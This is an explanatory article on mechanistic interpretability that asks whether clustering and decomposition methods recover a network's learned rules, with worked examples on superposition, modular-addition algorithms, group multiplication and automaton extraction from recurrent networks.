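# Can Unsupervised Clustering Recover the Rules a Neural Network Has Learned?

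## The question and the parts of a network it concerns

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the program gives good answers on many examples, and nobody writes down the rules the finished program follows. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer such programs. Some of its methods work without labels. A researcher gives them numbers from inside a network, without saying which concepts or rules to look for, and they return groups or parts. The question is whether those groups and parts match the rules the network has learned.

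Nobody knows the true rules of a network that learned from ordinary text or images, so nobody can check a tool's output against them and count the mistakes. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) at the AI company Anthropic tried to take a small language model apart. They looked for a single number that would tell them whether their method was working, but found none that satisfied them. Researchers therefore rely on indirect checks. They test whether a description in words predicts when a part becomes active, or they edit the part and watch the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), points out that these checks support claims of different strength, because a part can fit its description well and still play no role in what the network does. Comparing results across teams has not solved the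 problem either, since different teams that mapped the same AI reported different results, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*.

### Weights, neurons, layers and activations

A neuron in an artificial network is a small calculation. It takes several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function, the ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of the layer before it.

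For each input, every neuron in a layer produces one number, and the list of these numbers is the layer's activation. A list of two numbers is a point in a plane. The layer that Bricken and colleagues studied has 512 neurons, so its activations are points in a 512-dimensional space, which has distances and angles just as a plane does. The weights stay fixed after training, but the activation changes from input to input.

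For example, a very small network might have three inputs, A, B and C, each either 0 or 1, and training examples that follow the rule "yes if A and B, or if C". One set of weights implements this rule with a middle layer of two neurons. The first computes A + B − 1 and applies the ReLU, so its output is 1 when A and B are both 1, and 0 otherwise. The second copies C. A final neuron adds the two outputs and gives "yes" if the total exceeds one half.

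| A | B | C | First neuron | Second neuron | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

The network answers "yes" to five of the eight inputs: the four with C, and the one with A and B but no C. The middle layer produces only four distinct activations because it no longer separates some inputs, for example A alone and B alone. Training usually starts from random weights, and it could equally well end at different weights that give the same eight answers.

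### Features

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents. For example, a feature could be "the text is in French" or "the picture contains a dog's snout". In the small network, C is a feature, and so is the combination "A and B", which the first neuron computes.

Researchers do not agree on a stricter definition of a feature. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists several things that are called features, including single neurons, directions in activation space and circuit components, and attributes the confusion to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three working definitions without committing to any, though they wrote with one in mind, that a feature is whatever would get its own neuron in a sufficiently large model. The disagreement matters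 in practice because a tool that returns directions will look wrong to someone who expected neurons.

Researchers most commonly treat a feature as a direction in activation space. The further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. When several features are present, their contributions add up. Bricken and colleagues write an activation as a constant plus the sum of each feature's direction multiplied by its strength on that input.

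### Why one neuron can respond to several features

In the small network above, every feature has its own neuron, so much of the work of reading the network is labelling its neurons. Larger networks have rarely had this arrangement. Bricken and colleagues mention a neuron in Inception v1, an image model, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, one neuron responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic.

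Superposition is the best-known explanation. It means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is possible only if some of the features' directions are not perpendicular to each other. For example, a layer of two neurons can represent three features whose directions point to 12, 4 and 8 o'clock on a clock face, 120 degrees apart. If the vertical axis is one neuron's output and the horizontal axis is the other's, the vertical neuron responds to all three features, positively to the one at 12 and negatively to the other two. The horizontal neuron responds to the ones at 4 and 8.

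Projecting the activation onto a feature's direction gives a reading of that feature. If only the 12 o'clock feature is present, with strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two negative readings to zero, leaving the correct values. Shi and colleagues work through this example and show that the recovery is exact whatever the feature's strength. If the features at 12 and 4 are both present at strength 1, their sum points to 2 o'clock and the readings after the ReLU are ½, ½ and 0, so both features appear at half their true strength. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation sits at the centre of the clock, as it does when no feature is present, so no reading method can distinguish the two cases.

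Superposition is therefore most useful when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. If each of the three features occurs independently in one input out of a hundred, all three occur together about once in a million inputs. Elhage and colleagues showed that superposition can arise in training without being built in. They trained small networks to compress artificial features into a narrow layer and then reconstruct them. When five features were usually present, a network with two dimensions represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When features were rare, networks began to store more features than they had dimensions, and five equally important features formed a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

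Mixed neurons can also occur without superposition, so they are weaker evidence of it than they seem. If two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron, are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still perpendicular, and rotating them back undoes the mixing completely. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by how much the directions overlap and whether the features can be read back, not by the responses of single neurons.

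Bricken and colleagues found another way that mixed neurons can arise. In a simple case, a network has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features that never occur together, each followed by a different word. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the network predicts that feature's word perfectly but divides its prediction among three words the rest of the time, for an average error of about 0.8. If the neuron responds to two features, the network always divides its prediction between two words, and the average error falls to about 0.7. Training to reduce this error therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though no directions overlap.

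The dispute over what neurons do reopened in October 2026 with *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire that its author, Cammarata, presents as a working hypothesis. Cammarata rejects superposition as the explanation of the classic cases and argues that the cat-and-car neuron detects a pointed, V-shaped contour. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that the neuron also fires for V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes push its output in the opposite direction. Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's output) have one main role. The essay's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), studied a different Qwen model and found that most neurons have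 a single role or one that far outweighs the others, though some are genuinely polysemantic.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what activates a neuron and what it adds to the network's output. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the word "John" for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, so it makes the same contribution in response to unrelated inputs. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

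IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, replied to Cammarata that the essay sets too loose a standard for what counts as one meaning. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Nanda also worries that understanding some of what a neuron does is far from a guarantee that nothing is missing. The new results probably weaken the case for treating neurons as too tangled to interpret. They leave the question about rules largely unanswered, because even perfectly labelled neurons would have to be combined into a statement of what the network computes.

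### Working without labels

A supervised method starts from a concept someone has already chosen. For example, to find "cat" in a language model, a researcher collects activations from texts about cats and from other texts, then looks for a direction that separates them. An unsupervised method receives only the activations or the weights. It might find something nobody thought to look for, but nothing in its input marks an answer as correct.

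Unsupervised methods divide broadly into clustering and decomposition. Clustering assigns each activation to one group of nearby activations. Decomposition expresses an activation, or a set of weights, as a sum of parts, several of which can be active together. In the last row of the table, A, B and C are all 1, and the middle layer's activation is the point (1, 1). A clustering method has to put that point in one group, perhaps a group of its own. A decomposition can express it as (1, 0) plus (0, 1), one part for "A and B" and one for C, and can reuse both parts on other inputs. Groups tend to capture whole combinations of features, and twenty independent yes-or-no features can combine in more than a million ways.

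### Planted structure

Researchers don't know the right answer for ordinary networks, so they build cases where they do. They put features, rules or mechanisms into data or into a network, run the tool without giving it this information, and compare its output with what they planted. The small network is such a case. Researchers who write its training examples know the rule behind them, and those who set its weights by hand also know the steps it takes to reach each answer.

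A simpler method works for features and needs no network. The experimenter picks a set of directions, decides at random which features are present in each sample, and adds up the matching directions. The sums serve as activations. Elhage and colleagues said they made data this way because there was no ground truth for features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) likewise argues that the true quality of a tool's answer can be computed only on synthetic models. It also uses planted features to check whether the indirect scores that researchers rely on elsewhere rise and fall with true quality.

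Early planted data were small and clean. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) judged them too unrealistic to be informative, and the tests on real language models too noisy to distinguish one design from another. Their benchmark has 16,384 planted directions in 768 dimensions. Some of its features tend to occur together, and some are special cases of others, as "poodle" is of "dog".

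The results so far range from nearly complete recovery to nearly none. In the first case study of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the planted structure was 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The tools were several variants of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries of a large dictionary. Each variant had a dictionary of exactly the right size. Shi and colleagues report that when all features were equally common, a variant called TopK recovered 99.9% of the planted directions. Two others, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, accounted for about two thirds of the variation in the same data but came close to only three of the directions. Their scores for rebuilding the activations were respectable and gave no sign of this failure. Shi and colleagues also report that one method that splits weights recovered planted mechanisms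 in toy networks, including some with features in superposition.

Applying such a result to an ordinary network requires further assumptions. As Shi and colleagues put it, a good score establishes recovery for data made by that recipe. Nobody knows how closely a real network's features resemble the recipe. They might not be single directions. Some language models appear to arrange the days of the week in a circle, which needs two dimensions, although researchers still dispute what explains the circle. The features might also be present too often for a method that relies on sparsity, or the activations might fit several different sets of features equally well. Even a correct list of features does not include the rule that combines them. Someone who had found the directions for A, B and C in the small network would still have to discover that it computes "(A and B) or C".

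## What it means for a network to have learned a rule

When people say a network has learned a rule, they may mean one of three things. The task rule is the rule that generated the training labels. The input-output function maps each possible input to the trained network's answer. The mechanism is the sequence of steps the network uses to compute that answer. These can differ from one another, so evidence about one does not establish the others.

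### When the answers depart from the task rule

The function differs most plainly from the task rule when a network memorises its examples. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 113, where the sum wraps round to 0 on reaching 113, like hours on a clock. Their main network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. Early in training it answered all the training pairs correctly but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

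A network can also contain the mechanism for a rule before its outputs follow that rule. Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on addition formed the steps that work for unseen pairs of numbers before its accuracy on those pairs jumped. The jump came only when training removed the memorised answers.

Perfect accuracy doesn't show which general facts about a task a network uses. For example, a person who adds knows that a + b equals b + a and that adding zero changes nothing. Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, looked for such knowledge in networks trained on modular addition and similar operations. They note that any network with perfect accuracy gives the same answer to a + b and b + a, even if it is only a look-up table. They therefore removed every pair containing a particular number from the training data and tested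 the network on those pairs. Its answers to the two orders agreed more often than they would by chance, which is weak evidence that it had learned that order does not matter. No network could reliably add zero to a number that was missing from training. Kvinge and colleagues leave open whether the networks never learned that zero is special or whether the tests missed it. The test is hard because the training examples don't show how to read a number that never appears among the inputs.

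### Two networks with the same answers

The small network for "yes if A and B, or if C" adds the outputs of two middle neurons, ReLU(A + B − 1) and a copy of C. Another network can compute the same rule with a single middle neuron, ReLU(A + B + 2C − 1). Both output "yes" when the total exceeds 0.5.

| A | B | C | Two-neuron total | One-neuron total | Answer of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
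| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |

The two networks compute the same function, which matches the task rule on all eight inputs, but their mechanisms differ. The one-neuron network in effect gives one point for A, one for B and two for C, and answers "yes" at two points or more. No part of it represents "A and B". Its neuron outputs 1 both when A and B are present without C and when only C is present, so no calculation on that output could determine whether A and B are both present. A tool that reported an "A and B" part in this network would be wrong, even though "A and B" is part of the task rule.

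Setting a neuron to zero shows the difference. Without the neuron ReLU(A + B − 1), the two-neuron network gives the wrong answer on only one input, the one with A and B but no C. Setting the other network's only middle neuron to zero changes all five "yes" answers to "no".

Whether two networks compute the same function also depends on which inputs are allowed. If C could be 0.4, then with A = 1 and B = 0 the two-neuron total would be 0.4 and the one-neuron total 0.8, so their outputs would differ.

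A network can also compute a combination such as "A and B" without a separate neuron for it. In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks to compute "and" for all 4,950 pairs of 100 on-off inputs, usually with three inputs on at a time. The standard network had only 1,000 neurons. Each neuron multiplied every input by one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25, with no discernible pattern in which inputs got which weight.

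For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes: both weights positive, both negative, and two mixed classes with one of each. Suppose a constant of 0.05 is added before the ReLU, and ignore the other 98 inputs. When both inputs are on, a neuron with two positive weights outputs 0.25 and neurons in the other classes output 0. When only one input is on, neurons with two positive weights output 0.15, as do those in one of the mixed classes. Adding the outputs of the two unmixed classes, subtracting those of the two mixed classes and multiplying by four gives 1 when both inputs are on and 0 otherwise. Averaging over the many neurons in each class reduces interference from the other inputs.

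Every neuron contributed to every answer, even when Newgas gave the network enough neurons for each pair to have its own. Such a network represents "A and B" as a direction across all its neurons. Examining neurons one at a time would miss it, but a tool that looks for directions might find it.

### How a trained network adds on a circle

Nanda and colleagues worked out the mechanism of their main network in unusual detail. It is a one-layer transformer, a very small version of the design behind language models. An attention step combines information from different positions in the input, and a layer of ReLU neurons follows. A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if necessary. The network works with angles instead:

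1. It turns each number a into a point on a circle, with coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far round the circle each step goes.
2. It combines the two points to get the angle of the sum, using the identity cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching one for the sine.
3. It gives every candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.
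4. It adds up the scores from several frequencies and chooses the candidate with the highest total.

With a single frequency, the correct answer would barely stand out, scoring 1 against about 0.998 for the best wrong candidate. The wrong candidates that score almost as high differ between frequencies, so only the correct answer scores highly on all of them. The main network used five frequencies.

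The formula in step 3, summed over the five frequencies, explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing those frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. These results are strong evidence that the network uses this mechanism. The training labels contain only whole numbers, with no reference to circles or cosines.

### The Clock and the Pizza

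Networks that place numbers on circles can still add them in different ways. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two similar networks to add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which gives both numbers equal weight whatever they are. Both networks placed the numbers on circles, but the one with ordinary attention then used the method that Nanda and colleagues had described, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other network used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

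The Clock adds the two angles, which requires multiplying coordinates of one point by coordinates of the other. The Pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, inside the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2 o'clock. The midpoint of 12 and 4 lies in the same direction but nearer the centre, and the midpoint of 6 and 10 lies towards 8 o'clock. All three pairs add up to 4 on the clock, and their midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Each sum has its own line, so the network can get the answer from the line the midpoint falls on. Both ends of a line must give the same answer, which requires something like an absolute value, and ReLU neurons can compute that easily.

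The Pizza has a blind spot. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the exact centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The scores reflect this weakness:

- Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
- Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

For the correct answer, the factor that the two formulas share equals 1. The Clock therefore gives the correct answer the same score for every pair, while the Pizza gives it a lower score the further apart the two numbers lie on the circle. Zhong and colleagues turned this into a test called distance irrelevance. The result is the spread of the correct answer's scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, averaged over all differences and divided by the spread among all pairs. A value near 0 means the difference accounts for most of the variation, as in the Pizza. The network with constant attention scored 0.17 and the one with ordinary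 attention scored 0.85.

Another test, gradient symmetricity, compares how a score responds to small changes in the first number's point and in the second's. The Pizza algorithm uses only the midpoint of the two points, so the two responses should be the same. They were 99.37% similar in the network with constant attention and 33.36% similar in the other network.

Both networks combine several circles, which compensates for the errors of each one. When Zhong and colleagues left the Pizza network with a single circle, it answered only 32.8% of pairs correctly. It still used the Pizza method, but the function it computed no longer matched the task rule. The researchers also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the Pizza method in parallel, and others that did not represent numbers on circles.

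### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that the two methods are versions of a single method. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which implies, for example, that a number from 0 to 90 must be 10 if it leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

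This exact method needs a modulus that can be factored, such as 91 (7 × 13), so it does not work for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues argue that networks use an approximate version, in which each frequency selects a set of candidate answers without a sharp boundary, and several frequencies together identify the answer. They predicted that the number of frequencies would grow with the logarithm of the modulus, and the networks they trained matched this prediction well. Across a wide range of training settings, they could replace the first-layer neurons with simple fitted waves without losing accuracy.

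In their account, Clock and Pizza still differ, much as two implementations of a standard search procedure differ when they use different data structures. The description "several frequencies narrow down the candidates" is true of both networks, so it does not distinguish them.

In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that the two designs also compute in the same way at a finer level. They grouped first-layer neurons by frequency and studied the shape that each group's values trace out over all pairs of inputs. In the networks that Zhong and colleagues published, the supposed Clock and the Pizza both produced a filled disc, and two dimensions captured over 99% of the variation. They conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

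That conclusion seems too strong, given their own measurements. When they repeated the tests of Zhong and colleagues on many networks, neither test always separated the two designs, though they still called the difference in gradient symmetricity "very strong". They also found that some neurons in the networks with ordinary attention respond directly to the sum a + b, as the Clock requires. The two designs probably share most of their first-layer geometry and differ in how much attention adds to it. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) still describes the standard network as using the Clock.

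A mechanism can also look more complicated than it is if researchers analyse it in unsuitable coordinates. Earlier studies of modular multiplication found networks that seemed to use nearly all frequencies, with no simple pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a frequency analysis suited to addition. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition of exponents if every number is written as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. With these exponents as coordinates, the same kind of network uses only a few frequencies, and its neurons form clean clusters by frequency.

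### The dispute over group multiplication

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of elements with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. Another is S5, the set of 120 ways to reorder five objects. Combining two reorderings means carrying out one after the other, and the result usually depends on which comes first. Two teams trained the same kind of network, with one layer of ReLU neurons, to predict the combined reordering, but reached different conclusions about how it works.

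In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) argued that the network multiplies matrices. A matrix can represent each element of a group, so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two elements. On this account, the network looks up the matrices for its two inputs and multiplies them. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. This sum is largest for the correct answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the method is the one Nanda and colleagues described.

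Chughtai and colleagues found that the patterns predicted by two particular representations explained 84.8% of the variation in their main network's scores. Removing the remaining variation did not worsen the network's predictions. Other networks also used representations, but which ones varied between training runs.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the setup in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found no sign of matrix multiplication, except in a trivial case where the matrices are single numbers. They argued that the neurons test whether reorderings belong to particular cosets. A coset here is a set of reorderings with something in common, for example all those that move the object in position 1 to position 5.

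Such a neuron can test whether the combined reordering moves an object from position 1 to position 5. Suppose the first reordering moves the object from position 1 to an intermediate position. The combined reordering moves it to position 5 only if the second reordering moves the object from that same position to 5. The neuron gives the five possible intermediate positions the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for one input and the opposite values for the other. The two values sum to zero exactly when the intermediate positions match. A nonzero sum therefore rules out a move from 1 to 5. A ReLU neuron detects only positive sums, so other neurons have to detect the negative ones. Testing all 25 pairs of starting and ending positions identifies any reordering of five objects.

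Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on the reorderings of five objects (S5) and 100 on the reorderings of six. For more than 99% of the neurons, knowing the coset reduced the variation in the neuron's value, usually to almost nothing. When they flipped the sign of one input's contribution, accuracy fell to zero, but when they flipped both, it stayed perfect, as the cancelling scheme predicts. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, which also responds to negative totals, improved the networks' predictions. They also argued that most of the evidence for matrix multiplication fits their account equally well. For example, a network that counts the cosets shared by the correct answer and a candidate produces scores that resemble the matrix pattern.

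Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that each team had described a real property of the neurons, but neither had explained how the neurons combine to produce the answer. They noticed that the networks use small sets of vectors that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. For reorderings of four objects, the four corners of a tetrahedron form such a set, because every matrix in the representation maps the tetrahedron onto itself. A neuron built on one corner has both properties, because its values come from the entries of a matrix and are the same for all reorderings that send that corner to the same place.

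Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter test. A correct explanation should allow a short proof that the network is accurate, without trying all 14,400 pairs of inputs. They wrote programs that use an explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran them on 100 networks trained on S5. With the coset explanation, the guaranteed minimum was 0% for every network. With their own explanation, it was at least 95% for 45 of the networks, and the calculation took about a third of the time needed to check every pair. Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks. For roughly half, their explanation guaranteed nothing, and many of those networks departed from it in ways they could identify.

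A poor guarantee from a proof is not strong evidence against an explanation, because the explanation may have been translated clumsily into a program. A good guarantee is much more informative. By contrast, passing the interventions of Stander and colleagues was only weak support for the coset explanation. Wu and colleagues repeated those interventions on a network for which that explanation could not be right, and the results still appeared to favor it.

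Later work has mostly built on this combined picture. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) treats the matrix and coset accounts as unified. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for any finite group, training almost always drives each neuron to a single basic representation. The proof covers an idealised form of training on the complete table of pairs, with neurons that square their input instead of applying a ReLU. It explains why representations appear so reliably, but not how the ReLU networks in the dispute combine them.

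### What a claim of recovery has to specify

Researchers who claim that an unsupervised method recovered a network's rule should specify whether they mean the task rule, the function, or the mechanism. For the task rule, they can compare the method's output with the rule that produced the labels, but a match does not show that the network works that way. For the function, they need to check the network's answers on inputs outside the training set and report which inputs they covered. For the mechanism, they need evidence from inside the network, such as interventions or proofs.

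A claim about a mechanism should also specify its level of detail. "It combines several frequencies", "it takes midpoints inside a circle" and "this neuron computes this wave" could all be true of the same network. The broadest description would also fit a Clock network, while the narrowest might fit no other network. Two methods can therefore return different descriptions without disagreeing, and a method can be right at one level but wrong at a finer one.

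This affects how researchers should score tests with planted structure. Someone might train a network on labels from "(A and B) or C" and mark a method down for failing to find "A and B". If training happened to produce the one-neuron network, the method was right not to find it. To plant a mechanism, the experimenter has to control the weights as well as the labels, for example by compiling a known program into a network.

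## Clustering: grouping activations that lie close together

Clustering is the simplest way to look for structure in activations without labels. The most common method, k-means, needs only a list of points and a number of groups, k. It has four steps:

1. Choose k provisional centres, for example at random.
2. Assign every activation to its nearest centre.
3. Move each centre to the average of its activations.
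4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no activation changes group.

No round increases the total squared distance between the activations and their centres, so the groups eventually stop changing. Different starting centres can lead to different groups, and the researcher has to choose the number of groups, k.

A set of groups becomes an explanation of a network once someone attaches a behaviour to each group. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this kind of explanation a piecewise constant approximation, because it predicts the same behaviour for every activation in a group, namely the behaviour at the group's centre. The approximation should work well for a network with a limited number of distinct internal situations, and badly for one whose activations vary in many independent ways.

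### Extracting an automaton from a recurrent network

Clustering is best suited to recurrent networks that classify strings. These networks read each string one symbol at a time. After each symbol, the network computes a new activation, called the hidden state, from that symbol and the previous hidden state. The hidden state contains everything the network retains about the earlier symbols.

Many rules about strings can be written as a deterministic finite automaton, a machine with a fixed list of states, one of which is the start. A table gives the next state for every combination of current state and symbol, and some of the states count as "accept". For example, an automaton that decides whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s needs two states, "even" and "odd". It starts in "even", changes state on every 1, stays in the same state on every 0, and accepts the string if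 it ends in "odd".

If a network has learned such a rule, its hidden states should form groups that correspond to the states of the automaton. Researchers extract the automaton as follows:

1. Run many strings through the network and record the hidden state after every symbol.
2. Cluster the hidden states.
3. For each cluster and symbol, record which cluster comes next, and note the network's answer in each cluster.
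4. Merge clusters that lead to the same answers for every possible continuation.
5. Test the resulting automaton on new strings.

A network with two hidden neurons, a and b, can compute the odd-even rule exactly. Both neurons start at 0. After reading a symbol x, the network updates a to ReLU(a − 2b + x) and b to ReLU(a − 2b + x − 1), using the old values of a and b in both formulas. After each update, a − 2b is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even, so it can serve as the network's output. On the string 0110, the hidden state moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then to (2, 1), and back to (0, 0). No string produces any other state, so k-means with k = 3 finds three perfect clusters.

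| Cluster | Hidden state | Next cluster on 0 | Next cluster on 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | (0, 0) | P | Q | even |
| Q | (1, 0) | Q | R | odd |
| R | (2, 1) | P | Q | even |

Clusters P and R give the same answer and have the same next clusters, so step 4 merges them, leaving the two-state automaton. The network has two different hidden states that both mean "even". The merge removes this distinction, which is part of the network's mechanism but does not affect its answers.

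Setting k to 2, the true number of states, gives the wrong result because distance between hidden states is only a rough guide to whether they mean the same thing. The points (0, 0) and (1, 0) are closest together, so k-means puts them in one cluster, although one means "even" and the other "odd". From that cluster, a 1 can lead either back to the same cluster or to the other one. If the researcher keeps the more frequent transition and the more frequent answer, the automaton's answer for the string 0 is "odd", even though the string contains no 1s.

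### Early experiments

Researchers found groups in hidden states before they used such groups to extract automata. In 1990 Jeffrey Elman trained a small recurrent network to predict the next word in two- and three-word sentences, then clustered its hidden states. Nouns and verbs formed separate groups. Nouns split into animate and inanimate, and verbs split by whether they needed a direct object. The network learned these categories without being given them, because words of the same kind tend to precede similar words.

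Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, turned such groups into complete automata. They grouped hidden states by dividing each neuron's range into q equal intervals, rather than by k-means. This cuts the space of hidden states into boxes. With eight neurons and two intervals each, there are 2⁸ = 256 boxes. Their program started from the network's initial hidden state, tried each symbol in turn, and added a state to the automaton whenever the network entered a new box, so it explored only boxes the network reached.

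Different values of q could produce different automata from the same network, and several could classify every training string correctly. To choose among them, Omlin and Giles aimed for the coarsest division that still explained the training data. They also found that their networks' internal states became less stable on long strings. Networks with eight neurons, trained on 1,000 strings from a ten-state automaton, misclassified on average 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols, but 4.61% of strings of 100 symbols.

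In *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017) measured how often k-means extraction succeeds. They used the seven Tomita grammars, a standard set of simple rules for strings of 0s and 1s. One grammar accepts strings without three 0s in a row, and another accepts strings with an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s. For each grammar, they trained ten networks with different random initial hidden states and extracted an automaton from each at every k from 3 to 15, for a total of 130 attempts. They counted an automaton as correct only if it classified every test string correctly.

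On average, 75% of the attempts succeeded, ranging from 100% for the easiest grammar to 50% for the hardest. Many of the failures occurred because k was too small. The hardest grammar has a five-state automaton, but all the training strings had at least three symbols, and the extracted automata needed a sixth state to reproduce this minimum length. Attempts with k below 6 therefore could not succeed. With larger k, the extra clusters did little harm because the merging step removed them.

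Wang and colleagues compared the automata with the grammar, so these success rates don't measure how well the automata match the networks. For one grammar, the researchers extracted a fully correct automaton from networks that were still making mistakes. They also extracted incorrect automata from two small networks with nine hidden neurons. These automata got 93% and 98% of the short test strings right, while the networks got all of them right. On much longer strings, the automata made fewer errors than the networks. This could make them useful as classifiers, but they described the networks inaccurately on both kinds of string, because they left out the networks' errors on long strings and added errors of their own on short ones.

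### Kolen's objection

In the early 1990s, when this research was beginning, Kolen argued in *Fool's Gold* that clustering could produce an automaton where none exists. He started from automata theory, where two situations are the same state only if they lead to the same outputs for every possible future input. Clustering instead tests whether two hidden states are close together now.

The two tests disagree when small differences grow. For example, a number might double at every step and drop its whole-number part, while an observer records only whether it is below or above one half. Starting from 0.300, the number goes to 0.600, 0.200, 0.400, 0.800, 0.600, 0.200 and 0.400. Starting from 0.301, it goes to 0.602, 0.204, 0.408, 0.816, 0.632, 0.264 and 0.528. The observer's two records match for six steps and differ at the seventh. Using narrower regions would delay this difference but not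 prevent it.

Kolen showed the same effect in a recurrent network with three hidden units. He started it from 1,000 hidden states within 0.01 of one another. At first they all gave the same output, but after 17 steps they were split between two outputs, and after 50 steps they had spread across the whole range of states the network could reach. An automaton extracted from such a network would seem to change state at random, even though the network is deterministic.

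Kolen's other argument is that how complex a system's rule appears depends on how an observer divides its states into regions. He imagined an observer who notes at regular intervals whether a dot on a spinning wheel is to the left or right of a line. Each rotation gives a run of r's followed by a run of l's, whose lengths differ by at most one. The records of wheels at many speeds form a language that no finite automaton can recognise, because recognising it requires counting runs of any length. If the observer divides the circle into three regions instead of two, the records need a still more powerful type of grammar, even though the wheels have not changed.

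Wang and colleagues replied to Kolen by name. When k was large enough, they reliably extracted correct automata from networks that had started from different random hidden states, and they concluded that extraction is very insensitive to initial conditions. This is good evidence that networks trained on simple grammars form stable clusters, but it doesn't fully answer Kolen's objection. Kolen was concerned with nearby hidden states that drift apart inside one trained network, while Wang and colleagues varied the starting point of training.

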